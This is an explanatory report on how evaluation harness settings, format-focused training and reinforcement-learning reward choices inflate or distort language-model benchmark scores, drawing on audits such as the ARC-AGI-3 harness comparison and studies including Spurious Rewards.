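Agreement between the methods is not a reliable check on a score. GPT-OSS's two RedSage-Bench scores differ by only 1.2 points and are both close to chance, yet the model scored 84.7% in the common harness.

A few models had very large gaps between likelihood scoring and written answers, but most were far less affected. The median gap on RedSage-Bench was 2.8 points, about the effect of a modest change of template.

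### Limits, stop signals and other defaults

Several of the audit's worst cases happened before scoring began. For example, RedSage-Bench's software stops a response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 begins with a block of reasoning that contains a line break, so the software cut it off before the answer and the model scored 0%. Without that rule, it scored 85.9%.

Another benchmark, SecEval, allows five tokens per response, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests returned an error message. The harness stored the messages as answers, counted the occasional A or D in them as a choice, and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

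The third example is CyberMetric's prompt, which asks for a reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Gemma-4 often copied the X and scored 4.0%, while Foundation-Sec, a specialized model, returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions. CyberMetric's paper also specifies random sampling, but its released script does not use it. This difference changed the scores of eight of the ten models by at most three points, but Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with the script's settings and 57.2% with the paper's.

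Verma found a similarly abrupt threshold for response length. Qwen3-8B scored 51.55% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens and 92.04% with 512. With reasoning mode on and the same 256-token limit, the model used every token on reasoning, wrote no answer and scored 8.4%.

The order of the examples is also a harness setting. Hugging Face noted that this order could differ between MMLU implementations but did not investigate. Verma tested Qwen3-8B with the same five examples in five orders and got scores from 35.8% to 69.8%. The source's original order scored lowest. Five orders on one model are weak evidence of the average effect, but they show that the default order can be a bad choice.

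Errors like these can change a ranking even if nobody is trying to favor a model. When the audit moved all ten models to the common harness, nine shifted by at least three places on at least one benchmark. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from −0.47 to 0.73. GPT-5.4 never moved more than one place, but the audit appears to have ranked it by its repaired SecEval score. Under its original score of 0.3%, it would have climbed from last place to first.

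Scoring rules can also differ in what they reward. On SecEval's questions with several correct options, a model that picks only one of them gets no credit. On a task that asks which group carried out an attack, Llama-3.3 scored 44% when only the exact group counted and 70% when closely related groups did too. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models on three multiple-choice tests under six alternative scoring schemes borrowed from education. Many of the schemes changed the ranking more than rewording the instructions did, and "answer until correct" was the best predictor of which models users preferred on a public voting site. Because the schemes are meant to reward different abilities, two accurate scores on the same questions may not be comparable.

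### Agents and the services that run them

The choice of library seems to matter little for current reasoning models on a simple test. In December 2025, Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, compared four public libraries. They had differently worded prompts for GPQA Diamond and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% depending on the prompt and temperature.

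Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about three points, and repeated runs of one setup varied by a similar amount. The experiment rules out drops in score as large as those in the cybersecurity audit, at least for this model, but it could easily miss an effect of two or three points.

The harness can affect scores more when models act as agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, the model has to explore a code base, edit files and run tests. Switching the harness, which Epoch AI calls a scaffold, changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15%. A developer can therefore adjust the scaffold to one model until its score rises, as others do with prompt templates. For this reason, Epoch AI recommends using a standard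 scaffold to compare models, and leading commercial products such as Claude Code to measure what current systems can do.

The service that runs the model can also affect the score. Epoch AI sent GPQA Diamond questions to several open-weight models through different providers. Some providers returned empty or truncated responses, or imposed lower length limits than they advertised. Amazon's service did not receive the correct reasoning setting from the intermediary OpenRouter, so GPT-OSS performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort. New models, which evaluators want to test as soon as they come out, fared worse than established ones. The size of the differences partly reflects Epoch AI's method, which counted any request that still failed after up to three retries as a wrong answer. Epoch AI does not use that rule for the scores it normally publishes.

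Developers have reported gains from changing the programming interface alone. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI says its newer interface improves results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. MiniMax claims its own interface adds 23 points on tau-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated customer. Both companies have an interest in people using their interfaces, but an interface that discards part of a model's work between steps could plausibly lower scores by that much on a long task.

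### What the agent may remember

The largest recent example is from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can go on using its earlier work. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, so a fairer comparison goes row by row:

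| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |

More effort helps a lot when the model has only its notes, but hardly at all when it keeps its reasoning. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000 for the runs at maximum effort. By December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on a small news site, listed a score of 100% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, again with a provider adapter.

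The adapter is a much larger intervention than a formatting change such as replacing a colon with a dash, which leaves the model with the same information about the problem. The adapter lets the model keep conclusions that it would otherwise have to write down or work out again, and this is part of what makes an agent capable. The 36 to 60 points therefore do not belong under template match in the accounting line, and they don't measure how much a developer could gain from a better-worded prompt.

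The benchmark's scoring rule may widen the gap. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that, at launch, the score for a level was calculated by dividing the human's number of actions by the agent's and squaring the result, with a maximum of 1. An agent that forgot what it had learned and took twice as many actions as the human would get 25% for a level it solved. If the same formula applied in September, using 26% more actions than the human on every level would be enough to lower the total to 63%. Some of the gap could then come from wasted moves in games the model solved.

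OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports an overall increase from 7.8% to 38.3%. That is nearly fivefold, but OpenAI claimed only a tripling, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games.

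François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded that he accepts general settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for the benchmark, but not harnesses built to solve it or containing knowledge of its format. In an earlier test with Duke University, The Decoder reports, Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness made by hand for one known game scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Unlike a harness made for one game, retained reasoning can help with any long task.

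Chollet conceded that giving each provider its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", which he considers acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. This is reasonable for choosing which product to buy but less satisfactory for ranking the models themselves, because a provider with better memory software could rank above one with a better model.

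## How does training on a benchmark's format raise its score?

In the invented comparison, five points of model P's lead came from its greater familiarity with the task, which no change of template or extractor could remove. Models gain this familiarity through training, and a small amount of suitable data can increase it a lot.

### What the model learns

In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a model practices predicting the next token of a huge body of text. Format data works the same way, except that the text consists of test-like questions with their answers. Suppose one training example is the lettered tide question, ending in "Answer: B". The training software takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "B" as the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. With invented numbers, learning might go like this:

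| What the model expects after "Answer:" | Probability of "B" | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 0.005 | 5.3 |
| One of four letters, with no idea which | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| The letter of the option it believes | 0.80 | 0.2 |

A model can remove most of the error by learning that a letter belongs in that place. This requires no knowledge of tides, so a few examples may be enough. Learning this also helps when a harness reads only the first position, as in Verma's mismatched setup.

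Choosing the right letter is harder. The correct letter changes from question to question, so the model has to match a letter to the option it believes is correct. GPT-NeoX-20B, which scored about chance with letters, evidently lacked this skill. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) gives another example from DeepMind's Chinchilla models. The 7-billion-parameter version beat chance on MMLU only when it was scored on the text of the options, and only the 70-billion-parameter version did well with letters.

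Training examples also teach a model when to stop, because an end-of-text token follows the answer. This matters under a rule such as RedSage-Bench's exact match, which rejects answers with any text after the letter. If the examples include worked solutions, the model can also learn their layout, such as short steps followed by a final line that an extractor can read.

Ordinary pretraining can also teach lettered answers, as it did for the model that Gu and colleagues followed. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared small models before and after instruction tuning, which is training on requests paired with good responses. Models with relatively little pretraining improved a lot on lettered MMLU, while those pretrained on more than 10 trillion tokens improved little or not at all.

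Gamayun's developers had a budget of only 2.6 trillion tokens, so they used another model to write four multiple-choice questions, with lettered answers, about each of a set of web documents. They used only documents from the pretraining data, because new facts at this stage may make a model more likely to invent things. The questions therefore give the model practice in answering by letter but add little new knowledge, which is about as close as a developer can get to training on format alone.

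### How format data gets into training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give examples of training on the test task from developers' own reports. StableLM 2's developers rewrote parts of the pretraining data to look more like question answering, and the Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo developers mixed in instruction data. The Gemma and Llama 3 developers chose their data mixes partly by how trial models did on benchmarks, which can favor data that suits a test's format even if nobody looks at the format. Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a checker accepts, can have a similar effect.

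Some developers add the data near the end of pretraining, when the weight adjustments are getting smaller. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe two versions of a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. One version received some instruction data in the last 400 billion of its 2.8 trillion training tokens. For the other, the developers filtered out all instruction-like text. The scores, in percent, were:

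| Test | Without instruction data | With instruction data | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.2 | 52.5 | 6.3 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 46.5 | 57.0 | 10.5 |
| HellaSwag | 62.6 | 80.7 | 18.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.0 | 65.2 | 23.2 |
| GSM8K | 12.6 | 28.2 | 15.6 |

Li and colleagues call this score inflation, but some of the gain may be real learning, since instruction data can contain facts and worked mathematics. Their scoring rule may also have enlarged the gains on ARC-Challenge and on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. On both tests they scored the options by text and by letter and kept the higher result, which helps a model more if it has learned to use letters.

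Nvidia generates training data from the training questions that come with public benchmarks. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), one model wrote new questions in the style of MMLU's auxiliary training set, a collection of questions from other multiple-choice tests, and another model solved them. In a trial, this data made up 1 billion of 100 billion additional training tokens, and scores on other benchmarks hardly changed.

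*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the method to the training questions of many public benchmarks, and lists answer format among the features the new questions should capture. In another trial of 100 billion tokens, the data raised GPQA scores from 30.8% to 41.9%, but scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, rose only from 64.8% to 66.6%. Average scores rose by 1.9 points in programming and 0.3 in mathematics. The GPQA score started close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the model's initial MMLU-Pro score shows that it could evidently already answer multiple-choice questions by letter. The data must therefore have taught it something else that GPQA requires, perhaps some science.

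### Fifty-six models before and after the same training

Few developers release matched pairs like Bilibili's, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked for the effect across existing models. They used EleutherAI's harness to evaluate 56 base models, which have gone through pretraining but not instruction tuning, on MMLU and GSM8K. The models had 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided them into those from before and after November 2023, roughly when developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining.

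Newer models might score higher simply because their developers used more computing power. The authors therefore estimated each model's pretraining compute *C*, the number of arithmetic operations, as six times its parameters times its training tokens. They then fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here *A* is accuracy, *r* is the score from guessing, and *c* marks the amount of compute below which models only guess. Above that point, accuracy rises with log *C* at the rate α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. The coefficient θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute, which was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

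Next, every model received the same extra training. For MMLU, this was the benchmark's auxiliary training set, about 100,000 questions or 30 million tokens. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems, or 200 million tokens. Each model went through the data three times. Afterwards, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on both tests and no longer statistically significant. The older models gained the most, and some rose from chance by more than ten points.

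The training also changed the rankings. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, models moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved 21 places. Before the training, the Qwen 1.5 models looked better than the Llama 2 models, while the Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families scored about the same for their compute.

If practice explains the newer models' lead, older models given practice should gain a similar one. Researchers tested this by training copies of older models on the same data for one pass. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When they then trained both the copies and the originals, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test.

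### The lead depends on the letters

The newer models' lead on MMLU could also come from leaked test items. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked the same questions in two formats. The leaderboard they followed used the cloze format for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, so they added a lettered version of each, and they added a cloze version of MMLU. The table gives the size of the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points:

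| Test | Cloze | Lettered | Lettered, after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

The small gaps are not statistically significant. (The lettered MMLU gap is 6.8 points in this comparison and 7.3 in the main one.)

A model that had memorized the answers would probably do better in both formats, so leaked questions are an unlikely explanation. The paper concludes that newer models are better at multiple choice but do not necessarily know more. The HellaSwag result is stronger evidence that the extra training transfers between tests, because MMLU's auxiliary set includes training questions from ARC.

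There is no similar check for GSM8K. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model mathematics as well as format, so the result shows that such training can offset the newer models' lead, but not that the lead came only from format.

### Does practice explain the whole lead?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that training on the test task is the main cause of the newer models' lead. They assume that a model's date affects its compute and its amount of training on the task, and that all three affect accuracy. They estimate that this training adds 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, and that everything else that changed with time adds −0.4 and 0.0 points.

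However, the GSM8K estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a further improvement of about six points. The paper finds no evidence of other causes but cannot rule them out.

The argument also assumes that the extra training leaves all models equally practiced. This holds only if practice eventually stops helping and every model reaches that point. The authors cite older models catching up as evidence, but the assumption is supposed to help explain that result. The experiment with trained copies is better evidence, because the authors controlled how much practice the copies received. It was an easy case, though, since they used the same data to create the lead and to remove it. The developers of newer models used other data, and probably much more of it.

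Another assumption is that training a finished model has the same effect as mixing practice into pretraining. In a test of this assumption, a program classified models as old or new from their compute and accuracy. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. After the older models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, it was right about 52% of the time on both, where chance is 50%. The older models' scores after this training therefore look like those of newer models, although with so few models the program could miss subtle differences.

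The gap is unlikely to have closed because the extra training damaged the newer models. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and several other newer models did get worse under the authors' standard settings, so the authors switched to smaller weight adjustments for those models. In a separate check on MMLU, they searched for the best setting for each newer model and kept the older models' settings unchanged. The newer models' estimated lead moved only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

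Newer models may reflect some real progress even when they only match older models' scores at equal compute. They tend to be small for the amount of text they were trained on, which makes them cheaper to run but normally lowers accuracy for a given amount of pretraining compute. If they still match older models after the same benchmark training, better data or methods may have made up the difference.

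The results were less clear on harder tests. The same extra training removed the newer models' lead on GPQA, but reduced it by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems. Most of the practice questions had four options, while those in MMLU-Pro have ten. Cutting MMLU-Pro to four options reduced the remaining lead from 2.4 to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant. Some of the remaining lead therefore came from the mismatch in format, but the rest could be ability.

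*It's All Training* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that format alone explains differences in benchmark scores. Two 600-million-parameter models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs, did not give valid multiple-choice answers until they had further training on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 questions with lettered answers. Even then, both trailed a model pretrained on synthetic data by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones.

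The authors conclude that the synthetic data's advantage does not come only from its format. This is plausible, especially given the open-ended results, but the synthetic data also contained instructions and answer formats throughout pretraining, and brief training on them at the end may not provide as much practice.

Both models also stayed at chance on MMLU, which suggests that format training cannot help a model that is too weak. By the formula above, their pretraining took about 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models began to beat chance at around 10²² operations without practice, and at around 6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000 practice examples. The two models were therefore just below the point where practice starts to help.

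The newest of the 56 models dates from June 2024. If most developers have since adopted the same methods, differences in training may produce smaller score gaps between current models than the 7 and 19 points measured then.

### Training questions, prompts and test items

An earlier experiment compared format training with actual leaks. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, continued the training of four models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They started with the training questions of all their benchmarks, then added the test prompts, meaning the task descriptions and solved examples, and finally the test items. Averaged over the four models, the MMLU scores were:

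| Data used in the extra training | MMLU score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | |
| Training questions | 44.3% | 10.2 |
| Training questions and test prompts | 46.8% | 2.5 |
| Training questions, test prompts and test items | 77.7% | 30.9 |

The authors call all of this leakage, although only the test items are contamination in the usual sense, and they had by far the largest effect. Training on the exact prompt added much less to the score than training on the same kind of question.

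Adding the prompts to the training data raised scores by an average of only 0.1 points on seven question-answering tests without solved examples, but by 6.1 points on GSM8K and 10.5 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. The prompts for GSM8K and CommonsenseQA contained worked reasoning for the model to imitate, so the larger gains fit the idea that models learn the expected layout of a solution.

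Zhou and colleagues use phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to illustrate the value of training on test prompts. With the training questions alone, phi-1.5 scored 54.4% on a school reading test, already ahead of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA at 53.0%. Adding the test prompts raised its score to 55.8%.

Format training also lowered scores on some other tests. After training on MMLU's auxiliary set alone, LLaMA-2-7B fell from 25.9% to 0% on CoQA, a reading test with free-text answers, and from 13.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K. The model may have started answering every question with a letter.

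Training on all the benchmarks' training questions also lowered the similarity of the model's summaries to reference summaries from 8.67 to 0.25 on a 100-point scale. Ordinary instruction tuning raised this to 8.55, close to the 8.64 of a model that had the same tuning without the benchmark training, so most of the damage to the summaries was probably to output style. Programming did not recover as well, with the model scoring 20.7% after the tuning, compared with 28.7% for the model without benchmark training.

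The models were trained only on benchmark data, which makes such damage more likely. In Nvidia's trial, the multiple-choice questions made up 1% of the training mix, and other scores stayed largely stable.

### When the prompt changes

A model trained for one prompt can do badly with another. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, describe a PayPal system that recommends one of five actions for a planned product or policy change: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B for this system and tested it on 11 cases with two prompts. The model got 8 right (73%) with the system's usual prompt and none with a generic one. Of the three models they tested with both prompts, it scored highest with the usual prompt and lowest with the generic one.

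With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals run from 43% to 90% for the usual prompt and from 0% to 26% for the generic one. The drop is real, but its size is uncertain. Part of the drop comes from answer extraction, because with the generic prompt the models gave answers such as "delay_release", which the scorer rejected even though "delay" is one of the five actions.

A larger test on 50 cases shows how an incomplete prompt can favor the model trained on it. The usual prompt did not define the five actions. The authors added definitions and an instruction not to hedge, and tested the models again:

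| Model | Usual prompt | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | 62% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |

The fine-tuned model's lead over the average of the three commercial models fell from 19 points to 7, and none of the remaining differences was statistically significant. Fifty cases are too few to show that the models are equally good. Claude Opus 4.8 also helped label the cases, which could have favored it.

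The same fine-tuning recipe had very different effects on other models. It raised Llama-3-8B from 16% to 60%. The scorer could already read all of that model's answers, so the gain did not come from fixing the layout. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 46% to 6%, and 35 of its 50 answers became unreadable. Khedar and colleagues call this a failure to follow the format rather than a failure of judgment. But only 3 of the 15 readable answers were correct, no better than guessing among five actions, so the training may have damaged the model's judgment as well.

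## How much of the gain from reasoning training is format familiarity?

The practice questions in the previous section came with answers for the model to imitate. Developers of reasoning models also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and a program checks them. Papers on small open models have attributed gains of 20 to 30 points on mathematics tests to this method. In 2025, several research groups asked how much of that gain came from better mathematical ability rather than familiarity with the format.

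### A reward for the right answer in the right place

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes a group of responses to each problem. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), turns the rewards into an *advantage* for each response:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

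The training software then makes the words of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely.

Checking a final answer is "simple but brittle", as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, for the same reason as answer extraction on a benchmark. Many checkers look for the answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem whose answer is 18:

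| How the response ends | Responses | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{18}` | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
| "so the answer is 18" | 2 | 0 | −0.77 |
| A wrong answer | 3 | 0 | −0.77 |

The model solved the problem in five of eight attempts (62.5%) but scored 37.5% because two of its correct answers were not boxed. Training discourages those two solutions as strongly as the wrong ones, so the model soon learns to use the box. If it learns nothing else, its score still rises by 25 points. A base model that never used the box would start at zero and gain 62.5 points with the same mathematical ability. A checker that also accepted plain text would show no gain in either case.

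### From 0% to 69% without training

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how far the starting score depends on the prompt. They tested Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's mathematics models, before any reinforcement learning. The R1 template, which comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a conversation and asks for the reasoning and the answer between separate tags. Qwen's own template asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. The table gives scores in percent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and for the smaller model also the average over five mathematics tests:

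| Prompt | 7B, MATH500 | 1.5B, MATH500 | 1.5B, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0 | 21.2 | 7.9 |
| Qwen template | 50.6 | 33.0 | 24.2 |
| Four solved examples | 61.6 | 50.4 | 19.7 |
| The bare question | 69.0 | 61.8 | 33.1 |

Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the most familiar prompt. They did not have the training data to check this. The Llama and DeepSeek base models in their study were instead more likely to answer the question at all when it came in a template.

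Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with three of these prompts. With a suitable set of practice problems, all three versions ended up averaging about 40%, but the reported gain would be about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with Qwen's and 7 with the bare question. They conclude that a poorly matched template destroys ability that the training then rebuilds.

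With Qwen's template, the best result came from training on GSM8K, whose school problems are much easier than most of the test questions. Those problems could hardly have taught the model competition mathematics, so the training probably strengthened solution habits it already had. With the R1 template, training on a narrow set of problems led to a lower final score.

### Rewards that say little about the answer

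Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and replaced the correct answers with worse and worse signals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH500 in their setup, for 300 steps with each kind of reward:

| What earns the reward | Gain in points | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5% |
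| The correct answer, with only one practice problem | 26.0 | 75.4% |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters of the full gain. Shao and colleagues trace this to clipping in the GRPO algorithm, which limits how far a word's probability can move in one update. The limit affects likely and unlikely words differently, so even random rewards tend to reinforce what the model already tends to produce. When the researchers switched clipping off, any gains depended on chance.

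Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. After training with the weak or false rewards, it did so in 90% or more. Its responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Starting every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score to 64.4% without any training.

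These results suggest that the model learned more than where to put its answer. Rewarding it only for boxing its answers should fix missing boxes, but this produced less than half of the full gain, and no gain when Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response that contained Python. That restriction also discourages the model's best method, which could hide a gain from better formatting. Still, much of the improvement seems to come from using one familiar way of solving problems more often, rather than from better answer formatting or new mathematics.

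*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that putting lorem ipsum, a meaningless placeholder text, in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt. That is nearly as much as the model gained from training on random rewards.

Other model families responded differently. OLMo 2 7B improved only when correct answers earned the reward, and some Llama models got worse with the false rewards. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends testing new training methods on several families, with random rewards as a control.

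Leaked questions are another possible explanation for Qwen's behavior. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contaminated training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that false rewards activate memorized answers. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, a contest newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

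### Correcting the starting score

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested published models in one evaluation setup. They chose suitable sampling settings and templates for each model, used an answer checker that recognizes equivalent expressions, and ran every test with several random seeds. Repetition matters most on AIME, which has only 30 questions a year and where the standard deviation of a single model's score across seeds was between 5 and 15 points.

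In this setup, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH500 before reinforcement learning, rather than 49.4%. Three versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning scored 76.5% to 79.4%. These gains of 12 to 15 points were statistically significant, but about half the gain Shao and colleagues had measured with correct rewards.

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with Alibaba's official figures or those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly evaluated. For *Spurious Rewards*, replacing the starting score of 49.4% with 64.3% cuts the gain from rewarding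 correct answers to 14.2 points and the gain from random rewards to 6.5. The model rewarded for putting its answers in boxes finishes a point below the corrected starting score.

This calculation takes the starting score from one setup and the final score from another. If the better setup would also have added 15 points to the trained models, the original gains would stand. Chandak and colleagues could not rule this out for each paper, because they compared published scores without rerunning the trained models. However, the three trained models in Hochlehnert and colleagues' setup scored about the same as Shao and colleagues' best version did in Shao and colleagues' own setup. Careful evaluation therefore seems to help the untrained model much more than the trained ones, as we would expect if training had already fixed the problems with format and settings.

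Some gains were less fragile. Open Reasoner Zero, a version of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning, scored 83.9% on MATH500, up from 64.6% for the base model. On AIME 2025 it scored 15.7%, compared with 7.3% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned model could presumably present answers properly, so format is unlikely to explain the AIME difference.

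Oat-Zero, which Liu and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 28.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for its base model. On AIME 2025, the scores were 8.8% and 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older test. If the model had only learned to present its answers properly, it should have improved on the 2025 questions too, although the models could solve so few of them that a small gain would be easy to miss.

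### Preparing every model on the test questions

A careful setup can give each model a suitable prompt, but it cannot give it practice. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to equalize practice as well. Their method, test-time RL alignment, gives every model a short course of reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself before scoring it. It has two stages:

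1. The model trains on one problem with a known answer. For MATH500, this is a problem from the easiest of the test's levels. The model writes 32 responses at a time, earns a reward for each correct one, and repeats this for 100 rounds. The aim is to teach it what an acceptable answer looks like.
2. The model trains on the remaining test questions without their answers. It again writes 32 responses per question, and the most common final answer serves as the key. On MATH500, this stage runs for 300 steps of four questions, so the model sees each question two or three times.

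The main experiment compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that various groups had tuned for reasoning. In scores Wang and Heckel took from earlier papers, the tuned versions beat the base model on MATH500 by an average of 27.07 points. After all the models had been through both stages, the lead nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several tuned versions. The gaps were also small for the 1.5-billion-parameter models and on the other competition problems tested, from two years of AIME and from OlympiadBench. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

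The 27-point lead partly reflects differences in evaluation, because the direct scores came from papers with different setups. Four of the tuned versions also appear in *A Sober Look*, where their average lead on MATH500 was 14.6 points. Careful evaluation alone therefore seems to remove nearly half of the original lead, and only the rest needs an explanation that involves what the models learned.

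A Llama model shows the same pattern more starkly. Liu and colleagues had given Llama-3.2-3B extra pretraining on mathematics, then trained one copy by reinforcement learning. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model | MATH500, direct | MATH500, aligned | OlympiadBench, direct | OlympiadBench, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
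| Gap in points | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

The model reached 40% after very little practice, so it was probably not limited to 0.6% by its mathematical ability. But between 12% and 20% of the gap remained.

### Checks on the method

Training on test questions could let a model memorize them, even without the answers. Wang and Heckel therefore split MATH500 into two halves of 250 questions, trained 11 small models on one half, and tested them on both. Scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the gains do not depend on training on the test questions themselves.

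The method also makes related tests rank models more similarly. GSM8K answers are numbers, while MathQA is multiple choice, and alignment raised the correlation between their model rankings from 0.58 to 0.91. The choice of the single solved problem changed MATH500 scores by less than one point. With supervised training on 1,000 worked solutions, the usual way of preparing models equally, results varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset the solutions came from. Supervised training was also slower. For a small model on GSM8K, it took about 32 times as long as direct testing, compared with 6.6 times for the whole alignment procedure.

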